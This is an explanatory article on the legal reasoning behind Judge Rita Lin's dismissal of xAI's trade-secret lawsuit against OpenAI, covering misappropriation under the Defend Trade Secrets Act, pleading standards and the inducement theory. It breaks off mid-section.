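# Why Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI in June 2026

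## The dispute and the law that governed it

On 15 June 2026 Rita F. Lin, a federal district judge in San Francisco, dismissed a lawsuit in which xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, accused its rival OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. She had dismissed an earlier version in February, and this time she did not let xAI try again. According to *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Stempel, 2026), she found that xAI had shown neither that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to divulge confidential information nor that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have disclosed any. The account of the June order below relies on published reports that quote and summarise it.

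### The companies and the engineer

xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers questions, writes code and generates images. The company entered the market in November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company. Musk helped to found OpenAI and has since fought it in several lawsuits. On 18 May 2026, four weeks before Lin's ruling, a federal jury rejected his $150 billion claim that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had betrayed the company's original mission as a nonprofit. OpenAI calls the trade-secret case one more front in a campaign of harassment. Musk's motives had no place in the test that Lin had to apply, which concerned only what xAI had alleged.

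Li earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 2024 and joined xAI that February as one of its first twenty or so engineers. He helped develop and train Grok, and on his first day he signed an agreement to keep xAI's confidential information secret during and after his employment. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against him alleged that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled on 25 July 2025. On the same day he collected the last of about $7 million from selling company stock. He resigned on 28 July and was due to start a job at OpenAI on 19 August.

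xAI discovered the copying on 11 August during a routine review of security logs, according to its complaint as summarised in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). The company alleged that Li then confessed in two meetings and in a handwritten note, with a criminal lawyer present. Li has denied wrongdoing, as Stempel reported. The FBI is investigating him, and by the account in his own court filings its agents searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. He never worked for OpenAI, which revoked its offer.

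The secrecy agreement bound Li, and OpenAI was no party to it. To make OpenAI answer for what Li had allegedly done, xAI needed a rule that reached beyond the contract, and it looked for one in federal trade-secret law. From the suit against Li to the final dismissal of the suit against OpenAI took less than ten months:

- 28 August 2025: xAI sued Li, and only Li, for misappropriation of trade secrets, breach of contract, fraud and violation of a California computer-access law.
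- 2 September 2025: Lin, who also presides over that case, temporarily barred Li from generative AI work at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of all its confidential information in his possession.
- 24 September 2025: xAI sued OpenAI separately, pointing to at least eight employees whom OpenAI had hired away. Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), the law firm defending OpenAI, moved to dismiss on 2 October.
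- October 2025: xAI replaced its complaint with a first amended complaint. On 28 October Lin confirmed that the new version had made OpenAI's motion moot, as Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* recounts.
- 24 February 2026: Lin dismissed the first amended complaint and gave xAI until 17 March to file another.
- 9 March 2026: She refused to pause the case for six months while xAI investigated further, a decision covered in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).
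- March 2026: xAI filed a second amended complaint, which centred on a presentation that Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. OpenAI moved to dismiss again.
- 15 June 2026: Lin dismissed the second amended complaint without leave to amend.

xAI therefore filed three complaints against OpenAI, and Lin ruled on two of them. The original had joined the federal trade-secret claim to state-law claims for interference and unfair competition. By the time of the February ruling xAI was relying on the federal claim and on California's unfair competition law, according to Mealey's' *Judge Dismisses xAI’s Employee Poaching, Trade Secrets Claims Against OpenAI* (2026).

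### What counts as misappropriation

xAI brought its federal claim under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), a 2016 US law that lets companies sue over trade-secret misappropriation. Under the definition in 18 U.S.C. § 1839, almost any business, scientific or technical information, including computer code, can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The information can qualify "whether tangible or intangible", so a trade secret can be a method that an engineer describes aloud as well as a file that he copies.

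A company has a trade-secret claim only if someone misappropriates its secret. Under § 1839(5), a person can do that by acquiring, disclosing or using the secret.

Acquiring a trade secret is misappropriation when the person acquiring it "knows or has reason to know" that it was obtained by improper means. A person has reason to know if they have facts that should have revealed this, even if they never drew the conclusion. A company that acquires a competitor's document with no reason to suspect it was obtained improperly has not misappropriated it by acquiring it.

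Someone who got a trade secret by improper means misappropriates it by disclosing or using it without the owner's consent. A person who did nothing improper to get the secret can also be liable for disclosing or using it without consent if, at the time, they knew or had reason to know that it came from someone who had used improper means or who owed the owner a duty of secrecy, or that they had received it in circumstances that imposed such a duty on them. A further provision covers secrets acquired by accident or mistake, but it is not relevant to xAI's allegations.

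Congress defined "improper means" in § 1839(6) largely by example. The term includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and "breach or inducement of a breach of a duty to maintain secrecy". It expressly excludes reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works), independent derivation and any other lawful means of acquisition. Inducement, which means causing or encouraging someone to breach a duty of secrecy, was important to xAI because only Li had promised secrecy. OpenAI could not break Li's promise, but it would have used improper means if it had encouraged Li to do so.

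Suppose an engineer who has promised secrecy copies his employer's source code to a private account and then accepts a job with a competitor. He may well have misappropriated the code, but on those facts alone the competitor has not, because it has not acquired, disclosed or used it. That changes if a manager there asks for the files and takes them, knowing the engineer had no right to share them, or if his new colleagues build the code into a product with the same knowledge.

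Under the statute, inducement is a means of getting a secret, and on a strict reading there is no misappropriation unless somebody then acquires, discloses or uses the secret. Both sides nonetheless argued over inducement as a separate theory, and Lin considered it separately.

OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) used a shorter definition of misappropriation than the one Congress wrote. It quoted one of Lin's own recent decisions, *Flexport v. Freightmate AI*, to define misappropriation as either acquiring a trade secret by improper means or disclosing or using it without consent. That definition omits the knowledge requirement, which was one of the two grounds on which xAI lost in June.

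Section 1839 contains seven definitions, but none for acquiring a secret, using one or inducing a breach. Lin had to decide how much a company must do before its conduct counts as any of these, and most of the legal argument in the case was about that question.

Congress wrote an explicit rule on the movement of employees between competitors, an issue close to this dispute. A court that finds actual or threatened misappropriation may issue an order to prevent it. The order may not stop a person from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation "and not merely on the information the person knows". The rule governs remedies, so it did not decide whether xAI had a claim against OpenAI, but it shows that Congress did not consider what an employee knows from a former job sufficient reason to interfere with a new one.

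### What a judge decides on a motion to dismiss

OpenAI moved to dismiss each of the three complaints. A motion to dismiss is a request to end a case because the complaint, even if its facts are true, states no valid claim. Under two Supreme Court decisions, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), a federal judge deciding such a motion takes the factual allegations as true and draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour. The judge does not have to accept bare conclusions, such as a statement that the defendant broke the law. The judge then decides whether the remaining facts make the claim plausible, meaning that they support a reasonable inference that the defendant is liable. Those facts must show "more than the mere possibility of misconduct", a phrase from *Iqbal* that OpenAI's lawyers quoted.

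xAI's original complaint contained allegations of both sorts. In one sentence xAI asserted "on information and belief", a lawyer's phrase for something that the plaintiff believes without knowing it at first hand, that OpenAI had acquired its secrets through improper means. OpenAI's lawyers objected that this merely recited the statute, and a judge gives a sentence of that kind no weight. Elsewhere xAI made more specific allegations. It alleged that an OpenAI recruiter had sent Li a link to what xAI believed was a cloud storage location, and that the next day Li uploaded xAI's source code to a personal cloud account. A judge can assume that both events happened. But xAI did not allege that Li put the code in the place to which the recruiter's link led. OpenAI argued that xAI was trying to create the impression of a transfer without alleging one. The gap between the two events is a fair example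 of the difference between a possible claim and a plausible one.

A defendant's version of events matters little on a motion to dismiss. OpenAI (2025) filed a formal answer on the same day as its first motion, with copies of the recruiter's emails. It explained that the link opened a folder of documents about pay and benefits, and that Li could not upload anything to it. That explanation might have mattered a great deal if the case had gone further, but to win dismissal, OpenAI had to show that the claim failed on the facts xAI alleged. So although its lawyers told Lin the evidence would show that Li's recruiting presentation never took place, they argued that the claim failed even if it had.

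This way of screening cases is hard on a plaintiff when the defendant holds the evidence. A plaintiff whose complaint fails does not reach discovery, the stage at which each side can compel the other to produce documents and testimony. At the hearing before the February ruling, xAI's lawyers argued that they could not have evidence of OpenAI urging anyone to take code until they had discovery, according to the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. Tishler (2026), a trade-secret litigator, argued in *XAI V. OpenAI* that the difficulty is greater in AI cases than in a dispute over a customer list, because a company can notice when a competitor starts calling its customers but can rarely tell whether a stolen method has gone into a language model. Tishler added that courts have so far declined to relax the standard for that reason.

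In her June ruling, Lin assumed xAI's factual allegations were true instead of testing them, so she did not decide whether Li stole anything or whether OpenAI received anything. As heise online's *AI secrets* pointed out, she had no need to examine whether the allegations were true, because they would not have been enough even if true. She had earlier found xAI's evidence against Li strong enough to justify temporary restrictions on him, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which she signed in modified form. In February she wrote that xAI "may state misappropriation claims against a couple of its former employees", as quoted in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). She objected that xAI had sued OpenAI without plausibly alleging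 that OpenAI did anything unlawful.

xAI never reached a stage at which it had to prove anything, but some press coverage blurred this. Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* reported that Musk and xAI had "again failed to prove" their accusation. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* accurately reported that xAI "failed to plausibly allege" that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information.

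When Lin dismissed the case in February, she granted xAI leave to amend, which is the court's permission to file a corrected complaint. xAI could repair the faults she had identified, but it needed further leave to add new claims or parties. In June she refused leave and dismissed the case with prejudice, which means that the dismissal is final and xAI may not bring the same claims against OpenAI again, though it may still appeal. The ruling did not affect xAI's separate lawsuit against Li, which was still under way at the time.

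## The February 2026 dismissal and what it found missing

In February, Lin dismissed xAI's first amended complaint. OpenAI was the only defendant, but nearly all of the detailed allegations were about employees who had left xAI to join it. Lin wrote that xAI pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

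The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026), issued on 30 January, set out Judge Lin's tentative ruling in OpenAI's favour so that the lawyers could argue about her reasoning on 3 February. Her 15-page final order of 24 February reached the same result.

### The allegations about eight employees

xAI alleged that OpenAI had gone on a "hiring spree" and chosen xAI staff for "their access to particular xAI confidential information", as Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reported. The employees had worked on Grok or on xAI's data centres.

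The most detailed allegations concerned Li. xAI alleged that he disclosed trade secrets in a presentation to OpenAI while interviewing for a job. It also relied on his messages with an OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, including the one about the cloud storage link. According to *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules* (Belanger, 2026), Li had connected ChatGPT to the personal cloud account that received xAI's entire source code. The recruiter messaged him "nw!" four hours after he downloaded the code. xAI took this to mean "no way!", an excited response to news of the code, while OpenAI said it meant "no worries".

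xAI's original complaint arranged these events to suggest that OpenAI gave Li a job in exchange for the code. It alleged that Li's presentation on 13 July 2025 left OpenAI unsatisfied, that OpenAI then kept him waiting for more than a week, and that it offered him a job only after he had taken the code. OpenAI replied that this contradicted the claim that it had obtained trade secrets from the presentation. That reply is not very strong, since a presentation can contain secrets and still disappoint its audience.

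Jimmy Fraiture, another engineer, had dealt with the same recruiter on Signal. xAI alleged that, one day after accepting OpenAI's offer, he copied source code to a personal device using AirDrop, Apple's tool for sending files between nearby devices. He also allegedly took a recording of a staff meeting at which Musk discussed the company's plans, product roadmap and commercial contracts. About a month later, he started a similar job at OpenAI.

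xAI did not name the third main figure, a senior finance executive. It alleged that he had learned what he knew about AI data centres at xAI and then took a lesser role at OpenAI. When xAI contacted him with concerns about confidentiality, he answered with an obscenity and told the company to leave him alone. xAI presented his hostility as evidence that he had something to hide. It had much less to allege about the other five employees, and two of them appeared in the complaint only because they had changed jobs.

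### OpenAI's version of events

OpenAI's first motion to dismiss and its formal answer responded to the original complaint, but the amended complaint also centred on Li, Fraiture and the finance executive.

OpenAI said that it had not asked Li to download anything, that he had not told it about the code, and that the recruiter's link led only to a packet about pay and benefits. Li had never started work at OpenAI.

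OpenAI based its argument about Fraiture on xAI's own allegations. In its original complaint, xAI alleged that he copied the code on 31 July and kept it for at least a few weeks. It believed he then deleted it while on garden leave, when a departing employee is still paid but does not work. He joined OpenAI on 2 September, and OpenAI argued that he could not have used files there that he no longer had. This argument suited a motion to dismiss better than the explanation of the link did, because a judge could accept it without looking at evidence from OpenAI.

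OpenAI said that the finance executive left because he objected to what he considered unlawful activity at xAI, an accusation he had made in a demand for arbitration, and that he first had contact with OpenAI several weeks after leaving. If so, OpenAI could hardly have lured him away, but Lin could not settle that question at this stage. OpenAI also disputed xAI's allegation that he regarded xAI's data centre operations as its "secret sauce". The message xAI quoted used those words to describe the data centre team. A group of employees cannot be a trade secret, although what they know may include trade secrets.

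The companies also disagreed about what had happened before the lawsuit. Musk wrote on X that xAI had sent OpenAI many warning letters and had sued as a last resort, according to Courthouse News Service. OpenAI said its lawyers had repeatedly asked xAI which information it was worried about, so that they could investigate, and that xAI had not responded.

### Why timing and recruiter contact did not show inducement

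xAI had two ways to make OpenAI liable. It could show that OpenAI itself had committed misappropriation, or that OpenAI had to answer for misappropriation by its employees. Lin rejected both.

Lin found that xAI had alleged no facts, only conclusions, to show that OpenAI itself had acquired, disclosed or used xAI's secrets. That left inducement as xAI's main theory of OpenAI's own wrongdoing. That theory required some fact about what OpenAI had said or done to encourage the copying, and Lin found none. She wrote that Li and Fraiture had moved source code to their own devices, but "there is no indication that OpenAI told or encouraged them to do so" (quoted in the Daily Journal).

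xAI's answer was that the pattern mattered more than any single fact. At the hearing its lawyers argued that the "whole gestalt" of the allegations about individual employees was enough, as Atkins (2026), in *XAI Fights Uphill To Keep Alive OpenAI IP Theft Suit*, reported. Lin acknowledged the pattern in her order. She accepted that several employees had taken confidential information at around the same time, before leaving for OpenAI, and that two of them had been in touch with the same recruiter over an encrypted app. "Without more", she concluded, this did not support a plausible inference that OpenAI had encouraged the theft. Courthouse News Service reported that she found the allegations insufficient whether she took them individually or together.

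The same pattern would appear if OpenAI had only recruited xAI's employees. An employee who wants to keep his employer's files has to copy them before he loses access, so he will tend to do it shortly before he leaves, while he is talking to his next employer. Recruiters talk to candidates, and one recruiter may well handle several from the same company. Candidates can use an encrypted app to hide a job search from their current employer as easily as to hide a theft. The timing was good evidence that Li and Fraiture copied the files because they were leaving, but weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI had asked them to.

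OpenAI had made a similar argument about the substantial pay it allegedly offered Li and Fraiture, which xAI treated as a reward for bringing secrets. OpenAI said that AI researchers were expensive everywhere and that xAI had itself offered the two men millions of dollars in cash and stock. xAI had not alleged that OpenAI offered them more than they would have been worth without stolen files. OpenAI cited *Arthur J. Gallagher & Co. v. Tarantino* (2020), in which a judge in the same district dismissed a claim that a competitor had directed departing employees to take secrets. The plaintiff had no specific facts about such an instruction, and the employees could have taken the secrets without the competitor's knowledge, even if the competitor later benefited.

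The "nw!" message was the closest thing xAI had to a communication from OpenAI about the code. In her tentative ruling, Lin described it as a positive reaction to "an unknown statement by Li", and xAI could not say what that statement was. Lin addressed the dispute over the abbreviation's meaning in a footnote to the final order but did not need to resolve it. Even on xAI's reading, Belanger reported, the message did not show that the recruiter or OpenAI had requested the files or gained access to them. An excited "no way!" sent four hours after the download also could not have caused it, though it might have supported an inference about an earlier request if xAI had known what Li wrote.

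If Li had disclosed secrets in the alleged interview presentation, OpenAI would have received them, and xAI would not have needed to prove that OpenAI had asked for the source code. But xAI had alleged no facts from which Lin could infer that OpenAI knew the material was an xAI trade secret or that Li had obtained it improperly.

### Why possession by new employees did not show use

After finding no plausible wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, Lin considered whether it was liable as an employer. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. In her tentative ruling, Lin applied the version of this rule from her 2025 decision in *Flexport v. Freightmate AI*. Under that version, a company is liable only if it later used the stolen secrets, or if the employee used them after starting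 work, within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. Stealing secrets for the company's benefit before joining it is not enough to make the company liable.

An employer can be liable under this rule even if it has forbidden the conduct. OpenAI had stressed that it requires new employees to agree not to bring in or use confidential information from previous employers. Such an agreement may help show that a company did not induce theft, but it would not have protected OpenAI if one of its engineers had built xAI's code into its products. xAI offered no facts suggesting that this had happened. Lin considered each of the eight employees in turn.

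| Former xAI employee | What xAI alleged | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li | He uploaded the entire source code to a personal account | He never worked at OpenAI |
| Jimmy Fraiture | He copied source code and a recording of Musk before joining | Any fact showing that he used them at OpenAI |
| Finance executive | He knew about xAI's data centres and was hostile when xAI contacted him | Any fact showing that he used that knowledge at OpenAI |
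| Two employees who kept work chats | They shared information from the chats with an unnamed third party | Facts showing that the information was a trade secret, or that they shared it as part of their work for OpenAI |
| One employee who sought a data centre document | He tried to open it after starting at OpenAI | He did not succeed |
| Two other employees | They left xAI for OpenAI | Any specific act |

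Fraiture was xAI's best case for employer liability, because he had allegedly taken source code and then done similar work at OpenAI. An engineer who copies code the day after accepting a competitor's offer may well intend to use it, but Lin was concerned about treating that intent as proof of use. If she did, a company could be liable whenever it hired someone who had improperly taken files, even if it knew nothing beforehand, did not approve afterwards and gained nothing from them. She wrote in the tentative ruling that this was "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession". Courthouse News Service reported that she made the same point about hiring in the final order, writing that "mere possession" of trade secrets is not misappropriation.

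She tentatively reasoned that even if Fraiture had not deleted the files before his first day at OpenAI, xAI would have needed some sign that he used them there. She cited *Alert Enterprise v. Rana*, a 2023 decision from the same district with facts that looked worse for the new employer. The plaintiff alleged that an employee had met repeatedly with a competitor's chief executive, downloaded thousands of files, erased the evidence and returned nothing before starting work at the competitor. The competitor would not confirm that it had investigated him. The judge in that case still dismissed the claim against the competitor because nothing suggested that the employee had used or disclosed the secrets after joining.

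She was also unpersuaded by the finance executive's rude reply. People can be hostile to a former employer for many reasons, and she wrote that hostility "does not, without more, indicate use of trade secrets in a subsequent job". His lack of data centre experience before xAI suggested that he had learned the subject there, but it did not show that he used xAI's secrets at OpenAI.

A plaintiff can sometimes show that a defendant used its secrets without seeing inside the defendant's company. In *Flexport*, Lin allowed a claim to proceed where the plaintiff alleged that a former employee had kept its secrets and that his new company had quickly launched a product with functions similar to those in the stolen code. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* discusses another example, the self-driving car case *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019). A new competitor demonstrated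 advanced driving ten weeks after a key employee had left WeRide, and WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time. The competitor had also mounted its radar in the same unusual position as WeRide, where WeRide's code would work. The judge in that case found this evidence strong enough for a preliminary injunction. Lin's account of xAI's allegations includes nothing comparable. As Belanger noted, xAI's case might have been stronger if OpenAI's data centre strategy had begun to resemble xAI's after the finance executive arrived.

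Beck Reed Riden's October 2025 description of the amended complaint suggests that xAI did allege use. According to the law firm, xAI claimed that Li had opened his accounts from OpenAI's network and that OpenAI had built xAI's methods into its own training systems. This is hard to reconcile with the court's account. Lin discusses the employees individually in her tentative ruling but mentions neither allegation, and Li never started work at OpenAI. In February 2026 the firm wrote that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the secrets or incorporated them into its systems. If the complaint did contain a general assertion of use, Lin gave it no weight, since she found that xAI had not supported any such assertion with facts.

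Some commentary on the ruling instead overstated what xAI had to prove. Tishler, who wrote those posts for the firm, told Belanger that xAI had to show OpenAI "actually received and used" its trade secrets. The DTSA does not require both, because acquiring a secret with the knowledge the statute specifies is enough. xAI could therefore still hope to win without evidence from inside OpenAI's models.

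### Inevitable disclosure and the order against Li

Courts in some US states would have been more receptive to xAI's argument about similar jobs. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, a company can argue that a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that he will inevitably use its secrets, even unintentionally. A court that accepts this argument can act on the likelihood of future use.

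California rejects the inevitable disclosure doctrine. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Co.* (2002), a California appeal court declined to adopt it because it would in effect turn an employment agreement into a promise not to compete. California has a strong public policy against such promises, so an employer generally cannot stop a departing engineer from joining a competitor. The doctrine would let employers get around that policy by arguing that the engineer knew too much. The law firm Beck Reed Riden placed Lin's ruling in this line of cases, along with *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), a California decision on possession without use.

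*Whyte* is a state-law decision, but federal judges in California have taken the same approach to claims under the DTSA, the federal law behind xAI's main claim. OpenAI cited *Valeo v. NVIDIA* (2025), in which a judge refused to infer inevitable disclosure even though the employee had taken a document from his previous employer. OpenAI argued that although xAI did not use the term, its allegations about employees who had merely changed jobs made sense only if one assumed they would inevitably use what they knew.

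Because xAI could not rely on inevitable disclosure, it needed evidence of actual use, and the restraining order it had won against Li made that evidence harder to find. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which Lin issued on 2 September 2025, barred Li from generative AI work at OpenAI and, for the same period, from communicating about generative AI with any OpenAI employee. Belanger reported that the order led OpenAI to withdraw its job offer. Because Li never became an OpenAI employee, xAI could not argue that he had used its code in his work there.

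Beck Reed Riden concluded that an early victory over an individual can weaken a later claim against the company that meant to hire him. That is true, but it is not much of a criticism of xAI's decision. xAI believed that Li had a copy of its entire source code and was about to join its main competitor. Letting him start in order to build a better case would have risked the harm xAI was trying to prevent. The order also left xAI free to claim that OpenAI had acquired secrets earlier, through Li's alleged presentation in July 2025.

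### The unfair competition claim

xAI had also sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. It argued that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful because it violated the DTSA, and unfair because it harmed competition in the AI industry.

In her tentative ruling, Lin found that another state law, the California Uniform Trade Secrets Act (CUTSA), blocked this claim. CUTSA is California's counterpart to the DTSA, and it displaces other civil claims based on trade-secret misappropriation. xAI had not sued under CUTSA, but OpenAI had pointed out in its 2025 motion that the law displaces such claims anyway. xAI's argument that OpenAI had acted unlawfully rested directly on the alleged DTSA violation. Its unfairness argument failed for a similar reason, because the competitive harm xAI described came from the loss of its secrets.

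xAI tried to separate the hiring from the theft by arguing that OpenAI's poaching of its employees had harmed competition too. Lin answered that xAI had described the poaching only as a way of getting its secrets, and had given no other reason why hiring those people was anticompetitive. Hiring from a competitor is ordinary competition, so xAI would have needed an independent explanation of the harm.

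According to the Daily Journal, Lin's final order rejected the unfair competition claim because it relied on allegations of misappropriation that xAI had not adequately supported, which is a simpler reason than displacement by CUTSA. The difference would have mattered if xAI had fixed its federal claim. A plaintiff can revive an unfair competition claim that fails only for lack of misappropriation by adding the missing facts, but a claim that CUTSA displaces fails even if the misappropriation occurred.

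### The limits on a new complaint

xAI had until 17 March 2026 to file a second amended complaint, and Lin kept its permission narrow. Besides needing further leave for new claims or defendants, xAI could not, in words that Belanger quoted from the order, "otherwise change the allegations except to correct the identified deficiencies". It was therefore not free to start again with a different theory of unfair competition, or to bring Li and Fraiture into the case against OpenAI.

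xAI could add facts about OpenAI's own conduct to its complaint. Beck Reed Riden suggested three kinds that might be enough: instructions from a recruiter to bring confidential material, a job offer that depended on handing over secrets, or signs of xAI's information in OpenAI's products or internal systems. xAI had three weeks to find such facts, without discovery.

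## Inducement: why asking about past work was not enough

In February, Lin told xAI that it needed some fact about OpenAI's own conduct. In its second amended complaint, xAI cited the presentation that Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. The Washington Examiner's *Musk lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets dismissed* (2026) reported that xAI narrowed its allegations to focus on that event.

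Focusing on Li's presentation made sense after the February ruling, because the claim did not depend on Li transferring files or working at OpenAI. OpenAI's engineers would have learned xAI's methods as soon as Li described them. xAI could also now point to an act by OpenAI itself, because OpenAI had allegedly asked Li to present his earlier work.

The presentation, which the original complaint had treated as a disappointing prelude to the copying of the code, was now the alleged theft. Tishler wrote, in a post published with Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, that xAI's theory had narrowed by the end to "a single event", Li's alleged disclosure of the reinforcement learning and post-training techniques behind Grok 4. The complaint was slightly broader, since OpenAI said that the new text also dealt with the finance executive. Press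 reports of the June ruling discuss only Li.

### The methods OpenAI allegedly wanted

Post-training is further training that a developer does after a language model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, to make it better at following instructions and solving problems. Developers often use reinforcement learning at this stage, especially to improve reasoning on problems that take many steps. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and software adjusts the model to make highly rated behaviour more likely.

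Researchers have published a lot about both techniques, so neither is a secret in itself. A company's secrets are more likely to lie in the details, such as which tasks it trained on, how it scored the attempts and which approaches failed. Anyone could use Grok 4 after xAI released it in July 2025, but using a model does not reveal how its developer trained it.

xAI alleged that OpenAI wanted those details. By Stempel's account, it claimed that OpenAI knew its forthcoming update to ChatGPT "could not compete" with Grok 4 on complex reasoning. It also claimed that OpenAI was "lagging" in the reinforcement learning and post-training techniques that Li understood.

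Together these allegations describe a company that knew it had a particular technical problem, found someone who knew how a competitor had solved it, and asked him to talk about his work. Li's career strengthened the inference, because he had joined xAI the year he finished his doctorate and so most of his industry experience was there. Anyone who had read his CV would have realised that a talk about his earlier work might well cover how xAI trained Grok.

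The order of events also favored xAI more than before. The recruiter's "nw!" message came too late to have prompted the download, but a request for a presentation comes before the presentation and prompts it. A company that wanted a competitor's secrets would also be unlikely to ask for them outright. If only an explicit request counted as inducement, a careful employer could ask the right person an open question and let him decide how much to reveal.

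OpenAI's alleged lag in reinforcement learning explained why it recruited Li but did little to show that it wanted him to break his promise to xAI. A company that is behind in the field wants to hire people who are good at it, whether or not it wants a competitor's secrets. It would ask a candidate like Li what he had worked on and pay close attention to the answer. To show inducement, xAI needed something about the recruitment that an honest wish to hire him would not explain.

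### The arguments in March and April

OpenAI moved to dismiss the new complaint on 31 March 2026. MLex's *OpenAI moves for dismissal of x.Ai's amended US claim* (2026) quotes its lawyers as saying that the additions focused on Li and the finance executive "and not on OpenAI's conduct". They added that OpenAI "does not need or want anyone's trade secrets", least of all those of a company that was "failing in the marketplace and hemorrhaging talent".

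The remark about not wanting secrets countered xAI's account of the motive, but it could not help OpenAI on a motion to dismiss, because Lin had to work from the facts xAI alleged. The point about conduct could help, but OpenAI overstated it, since asking a candidate for a presentation is conduct. The real dispute was whether that request amounted to encouraging him to disclose secrets.

xAI responded on 14 April. As MLex's *OpenAI seeking to minimize its wrongdoing, x.Ai tells US judge* (2026) summarised its brief, xAI objected that OpenAI was recasting the disclosure of trade secrets in an interview as "simply asking a candidate about prior work experience". It argued that it had adequately alleged indirect misappropriation, which means getting a secret through someone else's wrongdoing. It gave two grounds: OpenAI's engineers knew or had reason to know that Li was improperly divulging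 secrets, and OpenAI had induced him to do it.

xAI's objection passed over a difference between what OpenAI asked and what Li said. An employer can simply ask about a candidate's experience, and the candidate can respond by giving away secrets. Both descriptions of the interview would then be accurate. But inducement depends on the employer's part in the exchange, so xAI could not establish it just by alleging that Li had said too much.

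OpenAI filed its final brief on 21 April. It argued that xAI was relying on speculation and on allegations made "on information and belief" about a presentation that might never have happened, according to MLex's *OpenAI files reply in support of dismissing of x.Ai's US trade secret* (2026). Federal courts often accept such allegations when the defendant holds the facts, provided that the plaintiff has some factual basis for the belief.

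xAI had few ways of finding out what OpenAI had asked. The people who would know were Li and OpenAI's own staff, and Li had good reason to stay silent. In October 2025, as Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit* recalls, Tishler had pointed out that anything he told xAI in the civil case could help the FBI's criminal investigation. If he refused to answer, xAI could ask the court to infer that the truth would have hurt him. That dilemma may help to explain why xAI had so much to say about OpenAI's motive and so little about its questions.

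### Lin's ruling on inducement

Lin wrote that xAI "equates asking a candidate about their prior work experience with encouraging the candidate" to give away trade secrets learned in that work (quoted in MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI*, 2026). She called discussion of previous work "a routine part of the hiring process" and found that, "without more", asking Li to discuss it did not support a plausible inference that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal anything confidential.

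Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported that she also considered it routine for OpenAI to work out where Li would fit best, and thought xAI was trying to make ordinary parts of hiring look sinister. An AI company with several research teams cannot place an engineer sensibly without knowing what he has done. If OpenAI was weak in reinforcement learning, it might have decided that Li belonged on a team working on it, and that would have been just as innocent.

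Bloomberg Law's article refers to questions put to a "new hire", but Li was a candidate who never became an employee. xAI therefore could not argue that OpenAI was liable as Li's employer and had to rely on what OpenAI itself did or knew during recruitment.

The reasoning follows from Lin's February ruling, which found no plausible allegation of inducement, only suspicious timing and contact with a recruiter, according to the Daily Journal. By June xAI could point to a request that Li talk about his past work, but he was free to do that. He had promised to keep xAI's confidential information secret, but he could still say that he had worked on reinforcement learning and discuss in general terms what made it difficult. The DTSA treats inducing a breach of secrecy as improper, and asking someone to talk about past work is not, on its face, asking them to reveal secrets.

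xAI could fairly complain that Lin had described the interview in almost the words it had objected to in April. On a motion to dismiss she had to draw reasonable inferences in xAI's favour, so why adopt OpenAI's description of the request? The likely answer is that xAI had not alleged a different one. heise online describes the alleged request even more broadly, as a question about Li's career so far. xAI had alleged a reason for OpenAI to want secrets and a disclosure of secrets by Li, but only an ordinary interview question to connect them.

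Tishler connects this gap to *In re Century Aluminum* (2013), in which a federal appeals court required a plaintiff who faces an equally plausible innocent explanation to allege facts that tend to exclude it. Tishler discusses the rule mainly in relation to what OpenAI's engineers knew, but also uses it to explain what kind of request to a candidate would be enough. It would be hard to find an innocent explanation for requesting specific confidential material, but asking about past work has an obvious one.

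### The risk to other employers

Lin also wrote that accepting xAI's argument "would potentially expose employers to liability any time they inquire about" a candidate's past work. Both Stempel and Bloomberg Law quoted that sentence.

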